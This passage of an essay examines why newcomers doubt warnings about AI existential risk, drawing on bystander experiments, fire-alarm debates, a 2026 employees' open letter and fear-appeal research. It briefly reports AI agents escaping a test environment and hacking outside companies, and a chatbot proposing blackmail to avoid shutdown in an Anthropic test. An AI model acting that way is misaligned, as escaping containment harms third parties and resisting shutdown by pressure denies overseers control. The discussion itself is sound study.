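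Proponents answer that the probability of AI catastrophe is not tiny. Pascal's original wager says that one should believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argued that the wager fails because the probability is minute and other equally improbable gods would punish the same belief, not because the reward is so large. For *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a writer preparing an article for the magazine *Asterisk* asked people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. The writer's own figure was about 1%. That is roughly the share of people with red hair, and people don't usually consider it too small to reason about.

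This is a good answer to a critic who says that any argument with huge stakes is a mugging. It is less persuasive to a newcomer, because the 10% comes from the argument she is discounting. If her own estimate is one in a billion, the warning still looks to her like a mugging. She and the speaker disagree about the probability, and describing the stakes can't settle that.

The estimate also doesn't show whether a particular person can do anything about the danger. Even if an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, it would be foolish to buy a charm against asteroids from a man in the street. Someone who asks for a donation therefore has to show separately that the money would help. The chance that it helps can be small without making the request a Pascal's mugging, since few people regard voting as one even though a single vote has only a tiny chance of deciding an election. A commenter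 on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* raises a different problem with counting future generations. As p(doom) rises, it becomes less likely that septillions of people will ever live, so an argument that counts them depends on a smaller probability. Advocates can avoid this objection by counting only people who are alive now or will be soon.

### Long arguments and missing background

The argument for existential risk from AI has many steps, and a listener who is fairly sure of each may still doubt the conclusion. Suppose there are six steps, and she gives each an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or 26%. A speaker who gives each step 95% arrives at 74%, though the two would not seem far apart on any single step. A listener who gives each step 50% arrives at less than 2%.

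A reader called celandine13, commenting on the original version of Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), recommends counting steps in this way. An outsider to biology can still tell that a claim which needs five hypotheses to be true is less likely than a claim which needs one. But the method can mislead, because almost any claim can look improbable if a critic divides it into enough steps and discounts each one slightly. Multiplying the steps of a single route also understates the probability if other routes lead to the same result. If AI could cause a catastrophe in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Much of the disagreement about p(doom) arises because proponents tend to describe many routes to disaster and critics a single chain. Not every listener applies the discount, since people often judge a detailed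 story *more* probable than a bare claim it contains.

Steps the speaker never mentions are harder to deal with. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines its title as the number of steps or concepts one person must share with another before they can communicate about the point itself. Yudkowsky introduced the idea in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, which argues that people evolved in bands of at most 200, without writing, where everyone knew roughly the same things. Someone who found a new oasis could tell the others where it was without explaining what an oasis was. A person who said something with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot, and if he grew indignant when doubted, he was crazy. Yudkowsky thinks people still judge speakers this way, although a modern argument may start a dozen steps from anything the listener knows.

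He gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this powerful because she knows how often simple theories have won in the history of science. Someone who doesn't know that history finds the remark only mildly interesting and thinks the biologist is infatuated with his own idea. The same thing can happen with the argument that a capable AI system may resist being switched off. A listener who believes that computers only do what programmers write will think the speaker has the silly idea that somebody will program in a wish to live.

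Yudkowsky offers no evidence for the story about bands, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it. He advises speakers to start from what the audience already accepts, since they usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. He also advises them not to hint that they know things the audience doesn't, because it sounds condescending. The weakness of the idea is that any speaker can use it to explain away a failure to persuade. Velikovsky's followers could have said their critics lacked the background. A listener who rejects a step may also have found a mistake in it.

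The advice also conflicts with Alexander's. A speaker who leaves out the background sounds crazy, but one who supplies it gives the newcomer a long, impressive argument in an unfamiliar field, the kind Alexander has learned to distrust.

### When to make an exception

Alexander thinks that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, it is a mistake to take strange ideas seriously. For example, he once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies and, almost in the same breath, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. He also mentions a finding that terrorists are disproportionately well off and college educated, and that many are engineers. He guesses that clever engineers have never lost an argument badly enough to learn to distrust arguments, but he offers a rival guess too, that engineering teaches people to see the world in black and white.

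A law student who commented on the 2019 repost raised a harder case, *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation with a single dissent. The student found the legal and scientific arguments of the time very convincing. A citizen who distrusted clever arguments for sterilising people against their will would have been right. But a citizen who followed Alexander's other habit of believing prestigious experts could easily have gone wrong, because many respectable scientists supported eugenics.

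The same caution would have led people to dismiss some true warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. To a layperson this was a strange claim with huge stakes and a long chain of chemistry behind it. Laypeople's disbelief did little harm because other scientists could check the chemistry, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases. Laypeople can decline to judge an argument without much harm when someone competent judges it in time. Newcomers to AI risk can rely less on specialists, because the specialists disagree.

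One reader of the 2013 essay objected that ordinary people already ignore arguments too often, and said he would accept more terrorists and homeopaths in exchange for a more rational public. Alexander replied that this would produce *many* new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who reasoned better. Neither had any data. Alexander concedes that only people who never learn to discount arguments they cannot refute can discover that something basic is wrong, so a society needs a few of them.

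For everyone else, the most useful exception is a prediction they can check. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening if the warning is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a 1% belief in the warning rises to about 4%. Three such events, if independent, raise it from 1% to 39%. The convincing argument raised it only to 1.5%. The speaker must have made the predictions in advance, and sceptics must have expected something else, or the ratio is close to 1.

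A speaker's wider track record can also help, but it is hard to score. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* considers how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's forecasts. After a long discussion, the writer conceded that the post should have either defended its overall claim about deference more explicitly or dropped it.

Domain knowledge helps by making a listener less likely to be convinced by false claims. celandine13 was once confused about AI but became fairly sure of what was going on after reading papers and textbooks and talking to friends who did AI research. For an interesting strange claim, celandine13 suggests checking Wikipedia and reading one scholarly paper, then reading more and asking experts if doubt remains. Another commenter answered that he knows people with science PhDs who sound just as confident in their judgement and think global warming is a hoax.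 A listener can test whether her own confidence is reliable by repeating Alexander's experiment with the best case for existential risk from AI and the best case against it. If each convinces her until she reads the other, her conviction is very weak evidence on this subject.

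## How other people's reactions and fear of ridicule shape belief

Few newcomers will study the best case on each side. It is quicker to look at whether anyone else seems worried, but this can badly mislead people. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill out a questionnaire in a room and then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only one of the ten students who each sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke reported it.

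The psychologists also tried groups of three ordinary students without any actors. Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups, or 38%. In the other five nobody did, even when the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to act as a student sitting alone, the chance of at least one report from a group of three would have been

1 − 0.25³ = 98%

One common explanation is that the students took each other's calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless, which is roughly what Latané and Darley thought. Another is that they suspected a fire but didn't want to look frightened. The two can reinforce each other, because a student who hides her alarm looks calm to the others.

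People can reasonably treat others' calm as evidence of safety if those others have judged for themselves. Suppose that someone judging alone reports dangerous smoke 75% of the time and harmless vapour 25% of the time (the figure for vapour is invented). A student's two neighbours are then nine times as likely (0.75²/0.25²) to both stay silent if what they see is harmless as if it is dangerous, and if she thought the chances were even, she should lower her estimate of danger to 10%. But if her neighbours are sitting still only because she is, she learns nothing from their calm, because they would do the same in either case.

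Later research suggests a more favourable view of crowds. Stalder re-examined a 1981 meta-analysis of experiments on helping, and separated the effect on each bystander from the victim's chance of getting help from anyone. As groups grew, the victim's chance of getting help rose when bystanders could communicate only in limited ways, and stayed about the same when they could communicate fully. Skeptoid describes a study of security-camera footage from three places, in which at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of real conflicts. But a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent. AI also differs from the smoke experiment because some people have already raised the alarm, and the question is whether others believe them.

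### Whether AI has a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the experiment in the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he argues that people in the smoke think they hesitate because they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really afraid of looking foolish.

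Yudkowsky's evidence is how people treat fire alarms. He can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. He thinks people leave anyway because an alarm creates *common knowledge*. Everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows, so they can walk out without losing face. He expects no sign of AGI to do the same, because people will always be able to argue about what each sign means. He concludes that anyone who waits until worrying is socially acceptable will wait until it is too late.

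Yudkowsky adds that experts can be as wrong as anyone about how soon a technology will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. At a conference where well-known researchers were agreeing that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. One suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. Yudkowsky concluded that their earlier confidence had been partly for show. It may have been, but researchers can reasonably expect AGI to take decades without knowing which smaller advances will come first.

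Some readers doubted his account of alarms. One pointed out that smoke is public too, and that people obey alarms because schools drill them to from childhood. Another said that an alarm makes him even less certain than smoke does, and that he normally ignores it. If the drilling matters, people could agree in advance how to respond to particular AI developments, instead of waiting for one that nobody can dispute.

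Grace (2021), whose group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, replied at greater length in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts that embarrassment holds people back, but doubts that alarms remove it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing as well. She also cites the 1979 Woolworths fire, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers were reportedly reluctant to leave before finishing or paying for their meals.

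Grace suspects that when fire alarms work, it is often because they give nervous people an excuse to act. Someone who gets up because of a bell doesn't have to defend her own judgment that she smelled smoke. A survey of researchers or a respected colleague who speaks up can provide a partial excuse, making worry slightly less embarrassing. *Beyond fire alarms* observes that people took precautions over the ozone hole, climate change and COVID even though there was no single moment when concern became acceptable. On this view, embarrassment slows society's response to a danger but doesn't stop it.

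Events since then fit Grace's picture better. Concern about AI grew in steps, after the release of ChatGPT, after the CAIS statement of 2023, and again in 2026. But Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain open to dispute. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* defines an alarm, roughly, as something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time. Nothing so far has produced agreement on that scale.

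### Private worry and public silence

The silent students illustrate *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many people privately doubt or worry, but each takes the others' silence to mean that they don't. Researchers can measure it by asking people both what they think and what they think others think. Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber did this for climate policy in a 2022 study. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the policies, but the average respondent guessed that only 37–43% did.

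Geiger and Janet Swim had earlier found that people worried about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they thought others weren't worried. They feared seeming incompetent more than they feared being disliked. This fear may be stronger with AI, because a listener can easily ask a technical question the speaker can't answer.

It is harder to tell whether Americans underestimate each other's worry about AI, because the polls described earlier measure only people's own opinions. There are signs that they might. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, claims that most people first respond with "ridicule, denial and disbelief", and recalls laughter at a White House briefing when a journalist raised the subject. Yet 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement in 2023. The campaigners may expect more ridicule than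 they would get, or people who agree with a pollster in private may still laugh in company.

Ridicule can also damage someone's career. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". When researchers keep quiet for that reason, outsiders can mistake their silence for a professional judgement that there is nothing to worry about.

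People expect others to treat them worse for holding stigmatised beliefs. Anthony Lantian and colleagues (2018) had French participants write either in defence of conspiracy theories about the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting or against them. Those who defended the theories expected others to judge them more harshly and were more afraid of being excluded. The study measured expectations, and others might treat them more kindly than they expect. A conspiracy theory about a massacre also carries far more stigma than concern about AI existential risk, which the heads of AI companies have voiced in public.

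The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that members of a group earn *idiosyncrasy credits* by being competent and following the group's customs. These credits let them depart from the customs later, though doing so uses the credits up. He later tested this by placing an accomplice who was usually right in groups of students solving a problem. The accomplice had more influence if he cooperated at first and broke the rules later than if he broke them from the start. Geoffrey Hinton had a lot of this credit when he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, after decades of work on the methods behind it.

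Peter Hurford turned a similar idea into advice for campaigners in a 2014 post about "weirdness points". He argued that people will tolerate only so much strangeness from one person, so campaigners should save their strangeness for the cause that matters most to them and be conventional elsewhere, for instance in how they dress. The earlier example gives this some support, since a single strange claim lowered a listener's belief in the speaker's next, ordinary claim from 0.98 to 0.83.

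The advice to ration unusual opinions has limits. In Hollander's account, the supply of points isn't fixed, because people can earn more credit by being right. Someone who hides her other unusual opinions may also lose more trust when her listeners discover them than if she had been open. And if every worried person keeps quiet to save points, newcomers will see only people who seem calm.

### When someone else agrees

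One person who speaks up can make it easier for others to do so, and she also gives listeners a second opinion. The model of trust from earlier shows how much this can be worth. In the earlier example, a newcomer's belief rose from 1% to 29% when a speaker she trusted at *r* = 0.8 made a claim that unreliable speakers make with probability *a* = 0.1. Call that speaker Ana. If the claim is true, Ana asserts it with probability

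*r* + *a*(1 − *r*) = 0.82

and if it is false, with probability *a*(1 − *r*) = 0.02. Her word therefore multiplies the odds by 0.82/0.02, or 41, and takes them from 1/99 to 41/99.

Suppose that Ben, whom the newcomer trusts just as much, now says the same thing after working it out for himself. The odds rise by another factor of 41:

(1/99) × 41 × 41 ≈ 17

which is a probability of 0.94. Her trust in Ana, which had fallen from 0.80 to 0.29, recovers to 0.92. A claim that made one speaker look unreliable makes two independent speakers look well informed, because two unreliable people would seldom hit on the same strange claim by chance. In the stock-market study by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, trust in the economist who predicted a crash likewise recovered as other economists agreed with him.

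All this depends on Ben's independence. If he merely repeats what Ana told him, he adds nothing and belief stays at 0.29. More generally, if there is a chance *c* that he is repeating her, the two statements together multiply the odds by

41 × (*c* + 0.82(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.02(1 − *c*))

| Chance that Ben is repeating Ana | Belief after hearing both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
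| 100% | 0.29 |

Even a 10% chance of copying removes much of the benefit. Two independent false alarms are very rare in this model (0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500), so a small chance of copying is enough to make it the more likely reason that both speakers are wrong.

People can also share a mistake without copying each other, for example because they all learned the same faulty theory. Suppose there is a 5% chance that everyone in a field would raise the alarm even if there were no danger. Then, however many of them raise it, their agreement can multiply the odds that the danger is real by at most 20 (1/0.05). A newcomer who starts out thinking the danger is 1% likely should end no higher than 17%, while one who starts at 15% could reach 78%.

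### How much the 2026 employees' letter should count

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

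The letter's signatories want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, which is less than asking for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who considers extinction very unlikely could sign, just as someone who expects no fire can vote for sprinklers. The letter is therefore better evidence that insiders take loss of control seriously than that they have any particular p(doom).

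The signatures are also far from independent. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Many signatories probably had this incident in mind. A newcomer who has already raised her estimate because of the hacking shouldn't raise it again for each person who reacted to the same news. The signatures can add only what insiders know and she doesn't, including how seriously people who understand such systems take the incident.

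Some people signed alongside their own bosses, and OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This makes signing much safer than admitting worry was in the days Clune describes. It also makes each signature weaker evidence, since an employee with mild doubts might go along with a thousand colleagues. But a letter that is easy to sign can help break a silence. Anyone at these companies can now see that worry is respectable there, which is close to what Yudkowsky thought an alarm would do.

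Sceptics point to what the signatories stand to gain. Opponents of AI regulation say that it would favour Anthropic, and any joint slowdown could protect the leading companies from competitors trying to catch up. But Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, writes that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees are about to become extremely rich, and a real slowdown could make their shares worth less. The signatories could therefore gain or lose from a slowdown, and signing required little sacrifice either way.

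A warning should count for more when the speaker expects to lose something by giving it, because an unreliable speaker would be much less likely to accept such a loss than to sign a popular letter. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let departing employees keep their shares.

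The shared community is a harder problem for advocates than the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which produced people who went to work in AI companies, universities and government. People who think AI will transform the world are also more likely to join an AI company. A sceptic might therefore say that there was a 50% chance of such a letter even if the danger were imaginary. In that case, the letter can at most double a newcomer's odds that the danger is real, raising a 1% probability to 2%, or 15% to 26%.

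Advocates can answer the charge of groupthink by noting that the signatories work for fierce rivals. Comparing them to doctors, whose agreement nobody dismisses as groupthink even though they also train at the same schools, is less convincing because doctors can check their shared beliefs against what happens to patients. A better answer is that some people changed their minds against their own interests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, took a long time to accept the warnings. PauseAI quotes him as saying that it is very hard for the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might be dangerous. For a newcomer, a few converts like him may be stronger evidence than another hundred signatures from people who were already worried when they were hired.

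A letter also records only the people who signed it. The companies employ many thousands of people, and a missing signature could mean disagreement, fear, indifference or an unread email. The Philadelphia Inquirer says, without giving a figure, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. An anonymous survey with a high response rate would be more informative than the letter or the newspaper's claim, because it would also count people who aren't worried and respondents wouldn't have to give their names.

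### Video creators as messengers

Most people will never read an open letter by AI researchers, and they may feel the signatories are nothing like them. Since 2025 several advocacy groups have therefore paid people with large online audiences to talk about AI. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One of its paid collaborations got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science programme, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

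In Hollander's terms, the groups are borrowing credit that the creators have earned on other subjects. A viewer who has learned chemistry from a presenter for years has reason to trust him, and if he talks calmly about AI catastrophe, the subject seems less like one for cranks. Creators can also reach people who would never seek out the topic. Janet Oganah, who took part in an eight-week fellowship for creators in Berkeley, mostly discusses AI in relation to work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many of her viewers are from the African diaspora. The fellowship required 60% of participants' output during those weeks to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation as well as catastrophe.

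View counts measure clicks, and without a control group they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Sponsorship also makes a creator's warning weaker evidence that the danger is real, because payment is a reason to give it either way. Green said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously. A viewer who sees the warning on five channels may think five people reached the same conclusion independently, when one organisation paid for all five videos.

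Competition for attention also encourages people to choose titles that attract viewers, even though such titles are a poor guide to how large the danger is. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the example of Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety. He made a video about a chatbot that, in a test by Anthropic, had proposed blackmail to avoid being switched off, but the video flopped. It got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from a real experiment in Anthropic's research paper.

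The movement's opponents also have financial backing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of impeding American progress. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of the technology. Kokotajlo, by contrast, complains that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

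### Believers have neighbours too

Someone who works on AI safety in Berkeley may spend her days with people who think humanity is in serious danger. Their worry can mislead her in the same way that other people's calm misled the students in the experiment. If fifty friends tell her that the risk is at least 20%, she may treat this as fifty independent opinions, although most of the friends read the same essays and discussed them with each other.

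Economists call one version of this an *information cascade*. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested it by paying students to guess which of two urns was in use. Two thirds of the balls in one urn were of one kind, and two thirds in the other were of a second kind. Each student in turn looked at one ball privately and then announced a guess. If the first two students name the same urn, the third should agree even if her own ball suggests the other urn, because she has two pieces of evidence against one. Everyone after her should do the same, and from then on the announcements contain no new information. The first two balls are both misleading one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3), and when that happens every student can reason correctly and still guess wrong. Students in the experiment usually did follow the earlier guesses.

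A cascade can spread either worry or calm. In most workplaces, an engineer who hears two respected colleagues laugh at AI risk may set aside her own worry about it. A new member of a community that formed around AI risk may instead set aside her doubt that the danger is real. She could also hurt her reputation there by putting the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 1%, which may sound naive or like an excuse for taking a job at an AI company.

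In the comments on Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay, a reader asked what evidence there was that AI would suddenly exceed human abilities, and complained that Yudkowsky and his colleagues simply assumed it. Other readers downvoted the comment to a negative score. Some members then defended it, saying that nobody should feel punished for asking such a question, and one supplied a reading list. The complaint was partly unfair, since Yudkowsky had argued the point at length elsewhere. But a newcomer with the same doubt who saw only the score would have had good reason not to voice it.

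## Fear, identity and the wish to avoid the subject

A newcomer may trust the speaker and have friends who worry about AI, yet still reject the warning because she can't bear to think about it. Campaigners often explain disbelief this way. PauseAI writes that people cope with bad news through denial or *compartmentalisation*, which means keeping a belief apart from the rest of one's life. Someone who compartmentalises might agree that AI could kill everyone and then go back to planning her retirement. Psychologists have studied several such defences, but mostly in research on health and hardly ever on AI.

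### Fear and the chance to act

A *fear appeal* is an attempt to persuade people by describing a threat. The best-known theory of how people respond is Kim Witte's *extended parallel process model*, from 1992. In this model, a listener first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If she isn't worried, she ignores the message. If she is, she considers whether the recommended action would work (*response efficacy*) and whether she could carry it out (*self-efficacy*). If she thinks she can do something useful, she deals with the danger. Otherwise she deals with her fear, which according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* may mean avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

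A smoker who hears about lung cancer knows that quitting would help. A newcomer who hears about extinction from AI could easily write to her legislator (high self-efficacy), but she may doubt that a letter would slow down any AI company (low response efficacy). If she does, Witte's model predicts that a frightening message will lead her to look for reasons to think the danger isn't real.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined experiments on 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Those who saw the more frightening message scored on average 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions or behaviour than those who saw a milder message or none. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Some kinds of message worked better than others:

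| Kind of message | Effect | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the listener can act or that acting works | 0.43 | Says neither | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | Recommends doing it repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | Stresses neither | 0.12 |

The first row fits a mild version of Witte's model, in which people respond less to a threat if nobody tells them what to do about it. It doesn't fit the stronger version, in which such a message backfires, because messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals made things worse. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though that comparison used only 21 samples.

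The table compares different studies, so something else about the messages may explain the differences. Experiments that varied efficacy directly have given mixed results. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). But in Wurtele and Maddux's experiment on exercise, the message with no efficacy statement had the largest effect of the four tested (1.42). Each of those four results came from only 40 people.

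Psychologists still argue about whether to use fear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. It is also easier to change what people say than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

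About four fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples concerned health. Most people in those samples probably already knew that smoking or unsafe sex is dangerous, and knew roughly what to do about it even if the message didn't say. Few newcomers to AI risk know either the danger or the remedy. Leaving a familiar remedy out of a message is different from describing a threat that has no obvious remedy, and the meta-analysis can't rule out that fear backfires in the second case.

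### Reminders of death

Some advocates think that talk of extinction fails because it reminds people that they will die. They rely on *terror management theory*, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, people control their fear of death by maintaining their self-esteem and a worldview that gives life meaning, such as religion or patriotism. When something reminds them of death, they defend that worldview more strongly.

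Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory to the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect most people to notice the slogan and then dismiss it in self-defence, and they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. They cite general research on death reminders and studies of cancer care and advertising as evidence.

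*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates an essay that praises their country or one that criticises it. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly than the others do.

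The largest attempt to repeat one of these experiments failed. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people with a design from 1994. About half followed detailed advice from several of the original authors, and the rest worked out the procedure themselves. Neither group found the effect. Defenders of the theory can point to the timing, since the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. At least one of the original authors had said that they would not run the study then. Klein and colleagues tried to address that concern, and they don't claim to have disproved the effect.

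Treger and colleagues report further failed replications, as do Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*. One failed replication concerns an idea that campaigners often bring up, that people reject AI risk because they want to think humans are special. *Are we truly special and unique?* describes an attempt in Spain to repeat a 2001 study in which reminders of death had seemed to make people keener to see humans as different from animals. The results did not match the original ones.

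Most of the hundreds of successful studies were too small to be convincing evidence against these failures. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. They think some effects are real but many individual results may be spurious, and they advise researchers to plan for a correlation of only 0.18, equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The typical study had about 28 people in each group, enough to detect such a difference only about a quarter of the time. If nearly all the published studies succeeded, many failures probably went unpublished. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack concludes more harshly that the same studies provide no credible evidence for the theory, apart from about 15 unusually strong results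 that someone might follow up.

One part of the theory has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, tested 3,447 people at 22 laboratories and found that a reminder of death brings further thoughts of death to mind. But the effect was stronger without a delay, contrary to the theory's classic account, in which people push such thoughts away at first and the thoughts return later. The finding also doesn't show that thinking about death leads people to reject a warning.

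Research on fear appeals tests this more directly, because people in 89 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples read messages that mentioned death. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, those messages had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't mention death. This gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues' view, but the margins of error overlap, and the messages that mentioned death still persuaded people slightly on average.

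Even if the theory were sound, it wouldn't clearly predict that people reject warnings about AI. Someone whose worldview includes faith in technology might dismiss a warning, but someone who already distrusts technology companies should hold on to that distrust and believe the warning more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee's estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% at a 2026 Harvard event with a talk on extinction from AI. These people had chosen to attend, so we can't infer much about those who would have stayed away, but at least some people can hear about the subject without rejecting the warning.

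### Reactance

People also resist pressure. Jack Brehm introduced the idea of *reactance* in 1966 to describe how people respond when someone threatens their freedom to choose. They may get angry, argue back in their heads or do the opposite of what the speaker wants. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) showed students messages about flossing and drinking. Forceful wording made the students angrier and more critical, which made the messages less persuasive. Later studies have mostly found the same pattern.

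Health researchers sometimes treat reactance as part of the defensive response in Witte's model, as *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* does in a trial of interactive stories about excessive drinking. But fear and reactance call for different remedies. A frightened listener needs something useful to do, while a listener who feels pushed needs to feel that the choice is hers. Telling people exactly which petition to sign could therefore reduce their fear but increase their reactance.

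A plain description of how AI might cause a catastrophe doesn't tell anyone what to do, so it should arouse little reactance. Telling people "You must support a ban" should arouse more, particularly in someone who uses a chatbot every day. Both predictions are guesses from research on flossing and alcohol, and people may feel differently about rules for companies than about rules for themselves.

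### What people have to lose

*Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence partly by whether one likes the conclusion. People usually can't believe whatever they please, but they can look harder for mistakes in unwelcome evidence. Ziva Kunda (1987) gave people an article that linked caffeine to a disease that affects women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, which suggests that the women's doubts didn't come from reassuring knowledge that heavy consumers have.

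Politics can provide a motive too. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) found that American Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of global warming after reading about free-market remedies than after reading about regulation, though the remedy has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct. By analogy, someone who dislikes regulation might doubt AI risk because its best-known remedy is regulation. The polls described earlier give this only limited support, because the political divide appeared on only some questions.

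Most disagreement is harder to interpret than the disagreement in Kunda's experiment. In the earlier model of trust, even a listener who has no preference about whether a claim is true will distrust the speaker if the claim seems improbable to her. To an observer, she looks just like someone who is protecting her feelings.

AI researchers have the most obvious motives to avoid the subject. One who accepts the warning may have to conclude that her life's work is dangerous, and perhaps give up a very large salary. Yoshua Bengio, who was slow to accept the warnings, said that he "didn't want to think too much about it" and that the same was probably true of others. PauseAI says it is unsurprising that some of the fiercest deniers of AI risk are AI researchers. But researchers also know more than most people about what current systems can't do, which might be a good reason for them to worry less.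 And money can't explain everything, since many AI company employees signed the 2026 letter despite having a great deal of money at stake.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on motives. He surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent that might escape control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off.

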